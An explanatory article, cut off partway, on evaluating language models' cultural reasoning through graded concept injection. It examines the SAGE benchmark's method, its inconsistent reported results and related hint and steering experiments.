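# Graded concept-injection prompts: testing whether language models lack cultural knowledge or fail to apply it

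## What the test is and which failures it tries to separate

Graded concept injection is a method for finding out why a language model misjudges a culturally loaded situation. An evaluator writes a short scenario in which a cultural concept matters and asks the model a question about it under three conditions. Zero injection adds nothing to the prompt, weak injection adds a one-sentence definition of the concept, and strong injection adds a detailed explanation. The scenario and question stay the same, and the change in accuracy between conditions is called the injection gain.

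The best-documented use of the method is SAGE, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for comparing models) from December 2025. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built it for *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* to find out whether models lack cultural knowledge or have it but struggle to apply it. That question is hard to settle, partly because a model can get knowledge from two places.

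### Knowledge in the weights, knowledge in the prompt

A language model is a program that continues text. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the program can predict the next piece of text well across a very large body of writing. Much of what that writing says about the world can then be recovered from the weights, and researchers call this parametric knowledge. The weights normally stay fixed once people start using the model. Contextual knowledge is whatever the prompt contains, such as the user's own words or a document added by a search tool. The model can use it for the current answer without changing the weights.

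*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) notes that models often ignore supplied text that conflicts with what they learned in training. Models can also follow the supplied text instead. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) gave three models a false statement about a named country's customs, and the share of answers that fitted the real custom fell by 32 to 47 percentage points.

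Evaluators mostly infer a model's knowledge from its behavior, because nobody can read a list of facts off the weights. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) counts output that follows from the prompt as contextual knowledge and all other output as parametric knowledge. This rule is attractive because it assumes nothing about how a model stores knowledge, but it also counts a lucky guess as parametric knowledge. Graded injection needs a somewhat stricter definition, in which a model knows X if it reliably produces or recognizes X under some prompt that does not contain X. Knowledge can be available in this sense even when the model answers a particular question wrong.

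### Cultural facts and cultural situations

One custom in Arif and colleagues' test set is that people in Indonesia do not open a gift as soon as they receive it. The researchers test this with a situation rather than asking directly whether Indonesians open gifts on the spot. A guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the model must say what the host should do with it. The right answer is to set it aside for later. To answer correctly from memory, a model has to recognize that gift customs are relevant, recall the custom of the right country and use it to choose an action.

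A scenario item is a question of this second type that implies the relevant concept without naming it. If the scenario states the custom, the item tests only reading comprehension. *CRISP* (2026), a project on judging culturally proper behavior, generates scenarios with instructions to include contextual cues that make a norm relevant without revealing it, and separately checks for leaks. Guo and colleagues rejected questions that only required recall, such as "What does a red envelope mean?"

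What scenario items are after has a published definition. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, define cultural reasoning as the capacity to select and justify interpretations or actions that depend on culture-specific norms, conventions and procedures, given a place and a context. They explicitly distinguish it from cultural facts, and also from control of style, from moral judgment as such and from general bias reduction. A response exhibits cultural reasoning, on their account, if it does at least one of the following:

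- applies a local norm or procedure correctly to the situation described;
- gives a short rationale that refers to the relevant norms;
- reconciles cultural frames that conflict;
- acknowledges variation within a culture;
- interprets figurative language, hints or rituals in context;
- makes stable choices when the wording changes but the cultural premise does not.

The definition and the list don't fully match. The definition requires justification, but under the list a response can qualify by applying a norm correctly without giving reasons. Multiple-choice scenario items allow this because they record the model's choice but not the basis for it. Graded injection is an attempt to infer something about that basis from the model's behavior.

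### Three ways to get the answer wrong

The simplest explanation for a wrong answer is that the model lacks the knowledge. The training text may have said too little about the concept, or a small model may have retained too little of it. Even strong models may lack knowledge of cultural norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four frontier models' estimates with survey ratings of 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies. The models severely underestimated how much societies differ, and for many scenarios they only weakly identified which societies were more accepting of the behavior. Prompts in the local survey language improved the estimates modestly, so part of the shortfall may be trouble reaching knowledge the models have, but most of it looks more like missing knowledge.

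A model may also have stored the relevant knowledge but not activate it, because the scenario does not name the concept and the cues are not enough to trigger it. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, built conversations in which a user hints at where they live, such as by mentioning a purchase from the French shop Fnac, and then asks for something like a temperature reading. After two hints, the best models almost always named the user's country correctly when asked, yet they still often answered in units that people there do not use. When instructed to work out the user's background before answering, the best models chose units as accurately as they identified the country, though smaller models still lagged. The instruction does not specify which countries use Celsius, so the models that improved must have already stored the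 convention.

In the remaining case, the model uses the relevant concept, whether recalled from memory or stated in the prompt, but draws the wrong conclusion about the particular situation. For example, it might correctly recall that a culture values indirect criticism and then recommend saying nothing about a dangerous mistake. *CultureForest* (2026), a benchmark in which every question depends on three cultural norms, claims that failures often come from misapplied rather than missing knowledge.

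Researchers commonly use "failure to apply" for both unactivated and misapplied knowledge, which causes confusion. Guo and colleagues combine the two when they conclude that models frequently fail to "retrieve and apply" what they know. Miao and colleagues put "fail to apply" in their title, but an instruction about the order of steps repaired many answers, which suggests that the knowledge was not being activated. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that picked the right meaning of a cultural expression in a quiz and then mistranslated it, and attributes such gaps partly to failures in "activating and utilizing" knowledge. A workable way to separate the two failures is to include the concept in the prompt. If mentioning it fixes the answer, the problem was activation. If the model still gets the answer wrong when given a correct statement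 of the concept, the problem is situated application, the step from the concept to the case.

### A worked example: yuan

Guo and colleagues give the Chinese concept *yuan* as a case of what they call cultural vacancy, a concept with no equivalent in the other culture. They warn against simply mapping it to the Spanish *destino*, "destiny". The item below is invented and does not come from SAGE. At zero injection, this is the whole prompt:

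> Mei grew up in Chengdu and Javier in Valencia. They met when he took the empty seat beside her on a crowded night train, and they were together for four years. Last month they separated. While they are clearing out the flat, Mei says to him: "A whole train, and you sat down next to me. Four years is what we had." She smiles and hands him his books. Javier does not know how to take this.
>
> Which reading of Mei's remark fits best?
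>
> A. Each of them was always going to reach this point, whoever they had met.
>
> B. What joined them has come to its natural end, and neither is to blame.
>
> C. Four years was too short, and she wants him to try again.
>
> D. Their meeting was a coincidence with no meaning.
>
> Answer with one letter.

The intended answer is B. Option A is roughly what a reader gets by putting *destino* in the place of *yuan*, and option D is what remains if the reader sees only chance. For weak injection, the evaluator places one sentence above the same text:

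> Yuan is a Chinese term for the connection that brings particular people into each other's lives.

For strong injection, a paragraph takes its place:

> Yuan is a Chinese term for the connection that brings particular people into each other's lives. People use it to explain why a relationship began, often after an unlikely but meaningful meeting, and why it ended. The Spanish word "destino" is a poor translation because yuan describes the tie between two people, not the course of one person's life. When a couple parts, saying that their yuan has run out lets them accept the separation without blaming anyone.

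The explanation follows psychologists' accounts of *yuanfen*, the fuller form of the word. *Serendipity in Relationship* (Hsu and Hwang, 2016) describes how people in Chinese cultural societies use it to explain why relationships start and end, and how attributing a break-up to a lack of yuanfen can make it easier to accept. *Culture as a catalyst for regenerative co-creation* (Liu and Huang, 2026) also treats it as a way of explaining good and bad outcomes by something outside the people involved. The answer key is open to some argument, because Hsu and Hwang call *yuan* the fatalistic half of the word and *fen* the voluntary half, and a Chinese reader might find option A more plausible than the key allows. For a real item, native speakers would need to settle this.

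Another problem with the strong text is that its last sentence nearly restates option B, so a model could match the wording without interpreting Mei's remark. Evaluators call this answer leakage.

Suppose now that a model gets a large set of such items wrong at zero injection, and that one kind of failure accounts for all the errors. The expected accuracy at each level would be:

| Cause of the errors | Zero injection | Weak injection | Strong injection |
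|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge missing | Low | Higher | Higher still |
| Knowledge stored but not activated | Low | Higher | Higher still |
| Knowledge present but misapplied | Low | Little change | Little change, unless the explanation does the interpreting |

The first two rows are the same because accuracy rises in both cases. The added text can teach a model that had never encountered the word *yuan* enough to choose B, and it can also help a model that had already stored the concept to recall it. The increases might differ in size, since a reminder can bring back more than the text contains (the one-sentence definition doesn't cover how relationships end), but no one has a theory of how large either increase should be.

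Let *k* be the share of items whose concept the model has stored, *a* the share of those in which the scenario activates the concept, and *u* the share of items with an active concept in which the model uses it correctly. Leaving lucky guesses aside, accuracy at zero injection is *k* × *a* × *u*. Strong injection supplies the concept on every item, so if the model uses supplied concepts as well as recalled ones, accuracy becomes *u*. The injection gain is the difference, *u* × (1 − *ka*). Because it depends on *k* and *a* only through their product, the gain cannot separate missing knowledge from stored knowledge that the scenario fails to activate.

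Suppose one model has stored 40% of the concepts and activates all of them, while another has stored all of them and activates 40%. If *u* is 0.9 for both, both score 0.36 at zero injection and 0.90 at strong injection, a gain of 0.54. The gain depends on the stored fraction *k* and the activated fraction *a* only through their product, so measuring the two scores more precisely cannot separate *k* from *a*. Misapplication is detectable, however, because a low *u* limits the strong-injection score.

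Separating *k* from *a* requires a different kind of evidence, and the obvious candidate is a knowledge check, which tests the concept without the scenario. *CultureForest* includes one that credits a model with a norm only if the model marks the norm true and the negated version false. Passing such a check may not show the kind of knowledge a scenario requires, and a usable estimate also needs controls for leakage and for the effect of simply adding text.

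### Why the cause matters

A model that lacks knowledge and one that fails to apply it can get the same accuracy score, but they need different fixes. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) make this case for ordinary facts. If a model never stored a fact, its main training needs to change, for example by using more data or a larger model. If it stored the fact but can't recall it, they suggest later training to improve its use of what it has stored, or more reasoning before it answers. The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 Wikipedia facts tested, but could not reliably recall 25–33% without such reasoning.

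*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) provides similar evidence. Supplying only the first token of the correct answer (a word or part of one) corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions with multi-token answers. These results suggest that a model may still know a fact when it answers wrongly. However, they concern facts with a single correct answer, and the survey comparison by Eriksson and colleagues gives reason to doubt that models' knowledge of norms is nearly as complete.

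A developer who concludes that knowledge is missing can also add retrieval, a system that looks up relevant documents and pastes them into the prompt. But Arif and colleagues found that whether models accept a stated norm depends on how the prompt presents it, not on whether it is true, so an inaccurate document can make a model wrong on a question it would have answered correctly without it.

Outside documents aren't necessary when a model has the relevant knowledge but fails to activate it. In the translation study, models first listed and explained the cultural expressions in a sentence, then translated it using those notes, and quality improved across several models. This works only if the explanations are correct, and a model with no stored knowledge of *yuan* would have to make one up. When a model misapplies its knowledge, documents and reminders probably won't help much, and training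 on worked examples of cultural situations seems more promising.

A developer still needs the diagnosis, because putting definitions into every prompt requires somebody to know which concept to define. Javier, typing Mei's remark into a chatbot, doesn't know that there is a word for what she means.

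## The three-level test in the SAGE benchmark

Guo and colleagues built SAGE around 210 cultural concepts and wrote 4,530 test items in Chinese and Spanish, about 22 per concept. They use zero injection for their main rankings because people in real conversations rarely explain a concept before relying on it. They use the other two levels for a diagnostic experiment.

### Concepts, scenarios and wrong answers

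The concepts fall into nine categories in three layers, ordered from what an outsider can see to what an outsider has to infer. The top layer is metaphor and symbolism. The middle layer, behavior and ritual, contains everyday life, modernity and individuality, and aesthetics. The bottom layer, values, contains patterns of thinking, ethics, social order, spirituality, and metaphysics.

Four experts chose the concepts: a professor of conceptual history and three researchers with doctorates in intercultural sociology, applied linguistics and cognitive psychology. They first compiled concepts that recur across cultures. For concepts specific to one culture, a language model proposed candidates and the experts decided which to keep. Each concept has a card with a definition from within the culture, notes on usage, at least one academic source and a note on whether its mapping onto the other culture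 is an equivalence, a partial overlap or a vacancy. When there is a vacancy, as with *yuan*, the experts keep the concept without forcing a match, so item writers can use the false equivalent as a trap. The panel is small for work that requires so much judgment, and only two of its members list Spanish among their languages.

The scenarios come from 15 templates, including a film discussion, a wedding, a mourning ritual and a tour of an art exhibition. Most are about what a symbol such as fire, a bridge or a butterfly means to people from different places. This focus is narrow for a benchmark in which only one of the nine categories concerns symbols.

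Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The GaoYao Benchmark*, a larger test collection that includes SAGE, describe its items as a mix of multiple-choice, true/false and open questions. For the wrong options, Guo and colleagues wrote templates for six kinds of response. Suppose Javier replies to Mei's remark about the seat on the train. Invented replies of each kind might be:

| Kind of response | Javier's reply |
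|---|---|
| Open inquiry | "I never thought about the seat that way. What does it mean to you?" |
| Projection | "Where I come from, people only say that when they want to get back together." |
| Value judgment | "Nobody should explain four years by a train seat." |
| High conflict | "That's just superstition." |
| Universalist fallacy | "Everybody in the world means the same thing by that." |
| False analogy | "So that's your word for *destino*." |

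Open inquiry doesn't belong with the others. Guo and colleagues rate it as low-risk and say it promotes dialogue, and Javier would probably do well to ask. Marking that reply wrong penalizes a model for a sensible answer. If it is marked right and the other options are insults, a model can pick it out by tone without using any knowledge of China. Guo and colleagues also tell item writers to avoid a simple split between right and wrong answers, but an accuracy score requires that split.

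Two reviewers rated each SAGE item from 1 to 5 on cultural fidelity, depth of inference and naturalness of language, and any item averaging below 4 on one of these was revised or removed. The reviewers agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.87 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But their agreement on the items' quality doesn't establish that most native speakers would choose the intended answer.

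### Three prompts and two differences

Guo and colleagues say the one-sentence definition at the weak level tests "basic semantic grounding", or roughly, whether it is enough to know what the concept is. The strong level adds a detailed explanation of how the cultures differ, and they treat the score at this level as an approximate upper bound on how well a model can do when given the knowledge explicitly.

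SAGE then splits the injection gain into two parts. "Explanation dependency" is the weak score minus the zero score, which measures how much a model improves when told what the concept means. "Integration capacity" is the strong score minus the weak score, which measures how much more it improves when given a long explanation to integrate into its interpretation of the scene.

Guo and colleagues work through only one case, a Spanish item that every model got wrong at zero injection and with the definition, but right with the detailed explanation. They say this text explained the concept "in this specific context". That is more than a general account of the concept, and it raises the problem of answer leakage.

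### Seven models and their curves

Guo and colleagues ran the three levels on seven models. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo are from OpenAI, the Qwen models from Alibaba and the LLaMA models from Meta. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. The number at the end of some names gives the model's size in billions of weights. Meta never released a Llama 2.5, so the label "LLaMA2.5-7B" is probably a mistake. The table gives the models' average accuracy and the two differences computed from it. The items are in Chinese except in the last row.

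| Model | Zero | Weak | Strong | Weak − zero | Strong − weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| LLaMA2.5-7B | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
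| GPT-4o (Spanish) | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

For the two OpenAI models, a single sentence produces nearly all of the gain. We would expect this if the models had stored the concepts and needed only a reminder, but also if most of the concepts are easy to pick up from a sentence. Oddly, GPT-3.5-Turbo stays within 0.03 of GPT-4o at every level, though it is a much weaker model in general. If the test depended heavily on stored cultural knowledge or on skill in interpreting people, the gap should probably be wider.

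DeepSeek-R1 starts almost level with GPT-4o but gains only 0.09 from the same one-sentence definition, compared with GPT-4o's 0.44. Perhaps its chain of reasoning had already retrieved the concept at zero injection, so the definition added nothing new, and its errors came from misapplying the concept until the longer text supplied some of the interpretation. Or it may have reasoned from the bare definition to an over-literal answer. The averages are consistent with both explanations, and checking its written reasoning on the items it got wrong would be the obvious way to tell them apart.

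The Qwen models improve substantially at both steps, which could mean either that they lack the knowledge or that they have it but need more than a brief cue to use it.

LLaMA3-8B's accuracy rises by 0.28 with the definition, then falls by 0.03 with the longer explanation. A small model may lose track of the question in a long prompt, but the drop could also be noise. Guo and colleagues give no error bars, but if half of the items are in Chinese, the standard error of an accuracy near 0.37 is √(0.37 × 0.63 / 2,265), or about 0.01. The true uncertainty is larger because a model is likely to get items on the same concept right or wrong together. If it always did, the effective sample size would be the 210 concepts, and the standard error would be about 0.03. Sampling noise could therefore explain LLaMA3-8B's decline, but not jumps of 0.3 or 0.4.

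"Integration capacity" is a misleading name for the second difference. By that measure GPT-4o, at 0.06, integrates explanations far worse than DeepSeek-R1, at 0.36, even though GPT-4o scores higher when given the explanation. Most of the contrast arises because a model already at 0.85 can gain at most 0.15 more. Dividing the gain by the remaining room gives 0.40 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for DeepSeek-R1, which is a smaller difference. Even that difference may exist only because the definition had already fixed GPT-4o's easier errors. "Explanation dependency" has a similar weakness, since a model can have a low value either because it doesn't need the definition or because it can't use it.

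### What Guo and colleagues conclude

Guo and colleagues write that high accuracy under strong injection "suggests" that models "often" possess the relevant cultural knowledge. Since the same models do badly when the prompt contains only the scenario, the researchers infer a gap between having knowledge and using it in a situation. They allow that some knowledge may be missing, since they attribute many zero-injection failures to inadequate grounding in the concept "rather than complete absence of relevant knowledge". They also suggest that the Qwen models may lack such grounding from training.

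The three scores alone don't establish the inference for GPT-4o, though it is plausible. The model's score more than doubles after one sentence, and we have background knowledge that it was trained on a large share of the public internet, so it has very likely come across most concepts that meet the panel's requirement of an academic source. The high score under strong injection can't settle the matter, because the prompt supplies the concept.

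The conclusion also fits some models much better than others. LLaMA3-8B and LLaMA2.5-7B never average above 0.38 at any level in either language. Guo and colleagues attribute these low scores to a limited ability to interpret cultural material, which would be a failure of situated application, but the models may instead be poor at following long instructions.

### Claims that do not match the scores

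Guo and colleagues report three patterns across their models. The first is that accuracy rises with the amount of background, which is true except for the small dips for LLaMA3-8B. The other two don't fully match the paper's full table of results.

From zero to strong injection, scores rise more in Chinese than in Spanish for all seven models, which contradicts the SAGE paper's claim that injection helps more in Spanish. The paper attributes the claimed difference to weaker grounding in the language or culture. The gap between the two gains is smallest for LLaMA2.5-7B (0.27 in Chinese, 0.25 in Spanish) and largest for Qwen3-14B (0.66 and 0.44). Measured as ratios, the gains are larger in Spanish only for DeepSeek-R1 and LLaMA2.5-7B.

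Four of the seven models start slightly higher in Spanish than in Chinese, but all seven finish lower in Spanish. The Spanish handicap therefore generally appears after the models have the explanation, rather than being present at the start and removed by it. This suggests that the models have trouble using the explanation in Spanish, or that the Spanish explanations and answer keys are harder to follow.

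The other claim is that abstract categories, such as spirituality and metaphysics, gain more than categories based on observable practices. This is mostly right for spirituality. In Chinese, six of the seven models gain more on spirituality than on everyday life, but only three gain more on metaphysics than on everyday life, and by 0.03 at most. GPT-4o gains 0.49 on metaphysics and 0.52 on everyday life. Each category has only about 250 items per language, if they are spread evenly, so a gap of 0.03 means little in either direction. Ethics is clearer evidence against the claim. Guo and colleagues list it among the categories where GPT-4o improves most, but in the table GPT-4o improves least on it in both languages.

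Part of the reason is that the text and the table contain different numbers:

| Quantity | Text | Table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, strong injection, Spanish average | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o, strong injection, ethics in Chinese | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1, zero-to-strong gain in Chinese | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, zero-to-strong gain in Spanish | over 0.60 | 0.46 |

The table is more reliable, because its averages match its category scores to within about 0.01. But the figures beside each weak and strong score, labeled as multiplicative improvements over zero injection, are inverted. For example, GPT-4o's rise from 0.41 to 0.91 is listed as ×0.45 (0.41 divided by 0.91) instead of ×2.2.

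A comparison with Korean adds to the confusion. Guo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B and DeepSeek-R1 in Korean on six of the categories and compared the results with Chinese scores. Those Chinese scores average 0.86 for Qwen2.5-14B, but the main table gives it 0.75 on the same six categories, even with strong injection. Guo and colleagues present the Korean results, especially on ethics and spirituality, as evidence that shared Confucian heritage helps models transfer what they know. The two models' scores are only 0.03 and 0.06 lower in Korean on spirituality, but 0.22 and 0.14 lower on ethics.

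None of these slips affects the main finding that added text greatly raises accuracy, but an odd pattern in the zero-injection scores might. LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B come from different companies and differ in size, yet their Spanish scores are within 0.02 of each other in all nine categories, while scores across the categories range from 0.04 to 0.26. Models with different training would normally diverge more. The most likely cause is something they share, such as the wording of the prompt or the way the evaluators extracted and scored answers. Scores this low are also below what guessing would earn on true/false or ordinary multiple-choice questions.

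### Later scores on the same items

Two papers from 2026 give reason to doubt the zero-injection scores themselves. Liu and colleagues ran SAGE on 23 models as part of GaoYao and found a median score of about 90 out of 100, high enough for them to call the benchmark close to saturated. The 23 models include GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-14B, which had scored 0.41, 0.40 and 0.23 in Chinese at zero injection. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *C-Mining*, tested a way of generating cultural training data and used SAGE to measure the effect. Before any of that training, their small models scored as follows:

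| Model | SAGE score in *C-Mining* (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 89.7 |
| GLM4-9B | 87.0 |
| Ministral3-8B | 79.8 |

In the original experiment, Qwen2.5-14B, which has twice as many weights as the model in the first row, scored 0.11 in Chinese and 0.15 in Spanish. That gap of about 80 points is larger than any gain Guo and colleagues report from injection. Neither later paper mentions adding definitions or explanations to the prompts. Both share several authors with SAGE, so unfamiliarity with the benchmark probably isn't the cause.

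Memorization is an unlikely cause too, because Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, more than a year before SAGE. Scoring is a more plausible cause. Liu and colleagues combine accuracy on the multiple-choice and true/false questions with a score for the open questions, where another language model checks which cultural points an answer mentions. Lenient checking could raise the total, but it could hardly raise it from 11 to 93 unless open questions made up most of the benchmark.

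The form of the questions also affects scores, as a comparison elsewhere in GaoYao shows. Liu and colleagues took an existing set of questions about everyday customs, added new wrong options and had a language model reword the text without changing the underlying facts. Qwen3-8B fell from 78 to 57 on the same 16 cultures, and the far larger Qwen3-235B fell by less than 5 points. A 21-point drop is large for a change in presentation, but it is only about a quarter of the gap on SAGE. The later teams may have used a different selection of items, or prompts that included some of the background, or the original experiment may have misread the models' answers.

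Until someone finds the cause, the low starting point in SAGE is weak evidence that models fail to apply cultural knowledge. If an ordinary prompt without background gets about 90% right, there is little failure to explain, and the jump after one added sentence may mostly come from removing an obstacle in the original setup. If the later scores are inflated, the original pattern could still be real. The *C-Mining* figures make the first possibility hard to dismiss, because they come from small, older models that nobody would expect to excel at cultural interpretation.

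High scores on SAGE would not mean that models have mastered the skill. On GaoYao's reworded questions about everyday customs, GPT-5-chat scored 70 across those 16 cultures. In *CCU-Bench*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 3,029 questions about symbols in China, Japan and Mexico and found an average score of 57.8%. They attribute the main errors to gaps in cultural knowledge, misread intentions and weak reasoning about conflicts between cultures, so their diagnosis includes both missing knowledge and poor application. The most difficult part was matching symbols across cultures, which is close to what SAGE aims to test.

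All seven models in the SAGE experiment are old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-3.5-Turbo dates from 2023, and Qwen3-14B, the most recent, dates from the spring of 2025. The obvious next step is to repeat the three levels with current models and a documented scoring procedure. No one appears to have published such a repeat, or a corrected version of the original results. The closest work with newer models is by Miao and colleagues, who vary the hints about where a user lives rather than the amount of explanation.

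The data should now be easier to get. Guo and colleagues promised to put theirs online in a future version, and Liu and colleagues have since released all of GaoYao's test sets, including SAGE. A faithful repeat would also need the original definitions and explanations, since a new paragraph about *yuan* could easily reveal more or less of the answer than the one given to the seven models.

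## The view that models hold the knowledge but do not bring it to the situation

The best evidence that models have cultural knowledge they fail to use comes from experiments that add only a hint to the prompt, rather than an explanation as SAGE does. If a model answers questions about Turkish life correctly once the prompt includes "I live in Turkey", the answers must have come from its training.

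Hints are useful because, in the formula from the *yuan* example, they can raise *a*, the share of stored concepts that become active, but not *k*, the share of concepts the model has stored. Accuracy with a hint is still *k* × *a* × *u*, and since *a* and *u* can't exceed 1, accuracy can't exceed *k*. Apart from lucky guesses, the score with a hint is therefore a minimum estimate of how much the model knows.

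### Naming the country

When someone asks GPT-4o in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, it answers orange. When the question is about pumpkins in Japan, it answers green, the usual color there. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, measured how common this pattern is. They assembled nearly 12,000 two-option questions covering Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States, most of them pairing a local answer with an American one. One question is "In which city do I most likely live?", with Chicago and Istanbul as the options. Others concern first names and everyday customs, or come from an existing test, CulturalBench, with the country names removed.

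The design varies the language of the prompt and whether it states a country:

| | No country stated | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| English | The question alone | "I live in Turkey", then the question |
| Turkish | The question alone, in Turkish | Both sentences in Turkish |

In the lower left cell, only the language suggests where the user lives. Veselovsky and colleagues call this the implicit setting and the right-hand column the explicit one. Their explicit–implicit localization gap is:

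> P(local answer | stated country + question, in English) − P(local answer | question, in the local language)

The gap was usually above 10 percentage points across seven models. It reached 68 points in Bengali for Aya 8B, a model built for multilingual use. Larger models had smaller gaps. The gap was 22 points for the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and 35 points for the 9-billion version.

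This formula changes both the language and the stated country, so a model that reads Bengali poorly will show a large gap even if stating the country has little effect. For the American questions, both sides of the comparison are in English, so weak language skills can't explain the gap. Gemma 2 9B chose the American answer 60% of the time with no country stated and 90% of the time after "I live in the United States".

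Veselovsky and colleagues also replaced the stated country with a smaller hint, a single word from the culture, such as "baklava", "lira" or "nazar" (a Turkish amulet) for Turkey. The gap still fell sharply for every model and language. The word "baklava" contains no information about Turkish first names, so a model that uses it to choose a Turkish name must already associate the two. One of the four words for each country is a city, which slightly weakens the result. "Istanbul" is also a possible answer to the question about where the user lives, so a model could match the hint to that answer.

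Two-option questions have another weakness, because a model could answer correctly by using the hint only to rule out the American answer. The researchers therefore made a version with five options, one from each country. With no country stated, Gemma 2 9B scored 0.23 on the French questions, barely above the 0.20 expected from guessing. With the country stated, it scored 0.86. If the model guesses evenly among the options when it doesn't know, it knew about (0.86 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 83%, of the answers. This estimate is rough, since a model can also rule out options it recognizes as foreign, but the model clearly had most of this knowledge.

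It is less clear whether the models had failed to activate this knowledge. GPT-4o refused to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions when the prompt stated no country. Refusals lower the implicit score, but refusing is reasonable when a stranger asks which of two names is theirs. Refusals can't explain the gap in general, because most of the other models failed to give a valid answer less than 1% of the time. Aya 8B, which has the largest gap, is an exception at 11% to 18%.

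The same objection applies in a milder form to models that do answer. A question in French may come from Dakar or Montreal, and a question in English from almost anywhere, so the added sentence supplies a missing fact about the user. High scores with that sentence are still good evidence of stored knowledge, but low scores without it may partly reflect an ambiguous question.

### Changing the model's state without adding text

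Veselovsky and colleagues also tried to activate the knowledge without adding words to the prompt. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers representing the text so far. The researchers recorded these numbers for prompts with and without a stated country and took the average difference, called a steering vector. They added this vector to the model's internal numbers while it answered questions that stated no country.

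In one version, they built the vector from the other countries and left out the one they were testing. A vector made without any prompts about Russia can't carry facts about Russian life. At most, it can push the model toward giving a local answer, and the model has to work out from the language which place is local. The five-option scores for Gemma 2 9B were:

| Country tested | No hint | Vector from other countries | Vector from this country | Country stated |
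|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| France | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Russia | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Turkey | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| United States | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The Russian result is probably the clearest evidence for this view. The score nearly doubled, although neither the vector nor the prompt, apart from the question itself, contained anything about Russia. The figures somewhat overstate the effect because the researchers searched for the layer and strength that worked best. The French score hardly changed, and stating the country remained much more effective than steering.

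A later steering method, CuE, gave similar results with rarer cultural knowledge. According to an abstract on the website OpenTrain, it drew out significantly rarer cultural concepts than prompting alone, and it still helped when the prompt already contained cultural context. The abstract concludes that models don't necessarily lack such knowledge, "though this varies across cultures".

### Hints that identify the user

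The conversations that Miao and colleagues wrote remove most of the ambiguity about who is asking, because the user's remarks point to one country. Their dataset, CAPRI, contains 4,992 conversations about 172 images, such as a thermometer or a room, with users from ten countries. At the end, the user asks for a temperature, distance, speed, area or price, or in a smaller set of conversations for a time of day or a rough quantity. Each conversation comes in six versions:

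- the final question alone;
- a full conversation with neutral wording in place of the cues;
- a conversation that stops after one cue;
- a conversation that stops after two cues;
- the full conversation with both cues;
- the neutral conversation with "I am from France", or another country, added.

The researchers ran two separate tests on each version. In one, the model had to name the user's country, and in the other, it had to answer the user's question with a number and a unit. They graded only the unit, because each country's convention gives the question a definite right answer. People who had lived in the countries chose the expected unit 91% of the time, so the cues were clear enough for a human reader.

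With no cues, the models almost never named the right country, and their units were right 30% to 60% of the time. With a single cue, they named the right country about 80% of the time, but their choice of units improved much more slowly. The prompt for the unit test already told the model to suit its answer to the user's "preference and cultural background", so the wrong units can't be explained by a failure to mention culture.

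The two percentages are hard to compare directly, however. A model that ignored the user and always answered in metric units and US dollars would get about 74% of the units right, because most of the ten countries are metric. A model that always named the same country would be right only about 10% of the time. Some cues also nearly reveal the correct unit. In one conversation about the distance between two cats, the user remarks that it feels like 25 °C, which suggests meters even if the model can't identify the country.

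Comparing unit scores under different instructions avoids the first of these problems. Letting the models reason before answering improved their choice of units, but telling them to work out the user's background first improved it more. Even that instruction left a gap for the smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and Google's Gemma 4.

The smaller models' written reasoning suggests that they often failed to infer the unit from the user's country. Miao and colleagues used text patterns to count how often a model made this inference explicitly. Under the step-by-step instruction, Gemma 4 did so in 93% of cases at 31 billion weights, but in 37% and 3% at the two smaller sizes. Qwen3-VL did so in 97% of cases at 32 billion weights and 71% at 8 billion. The patterns miss inferences made without a word like "so" or "therefore", so the true shares are probably higher. Even so, telling a small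 model to think about the user's background doesn't seem to be enough to make it use that inference in its answer.

For Llama 3.2 11B, the gap between naming the country and choosing the unit stayed wide even when users said outright where they came from. A failure to activate knowledge is a poor explanation for this on its own. The model may lack knowledge of the units, or it may fail to connect them to the question.

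### Asking in the local language

Translating a question adds no facts, so if a model answers it better in one language than another, the knowledge must be easier to reach from that language. Measuring this is difficult because models also understand some languages better than others. A model might recall a Nepali festival more readily in Nepali and still score higher in English because it reads English much better.

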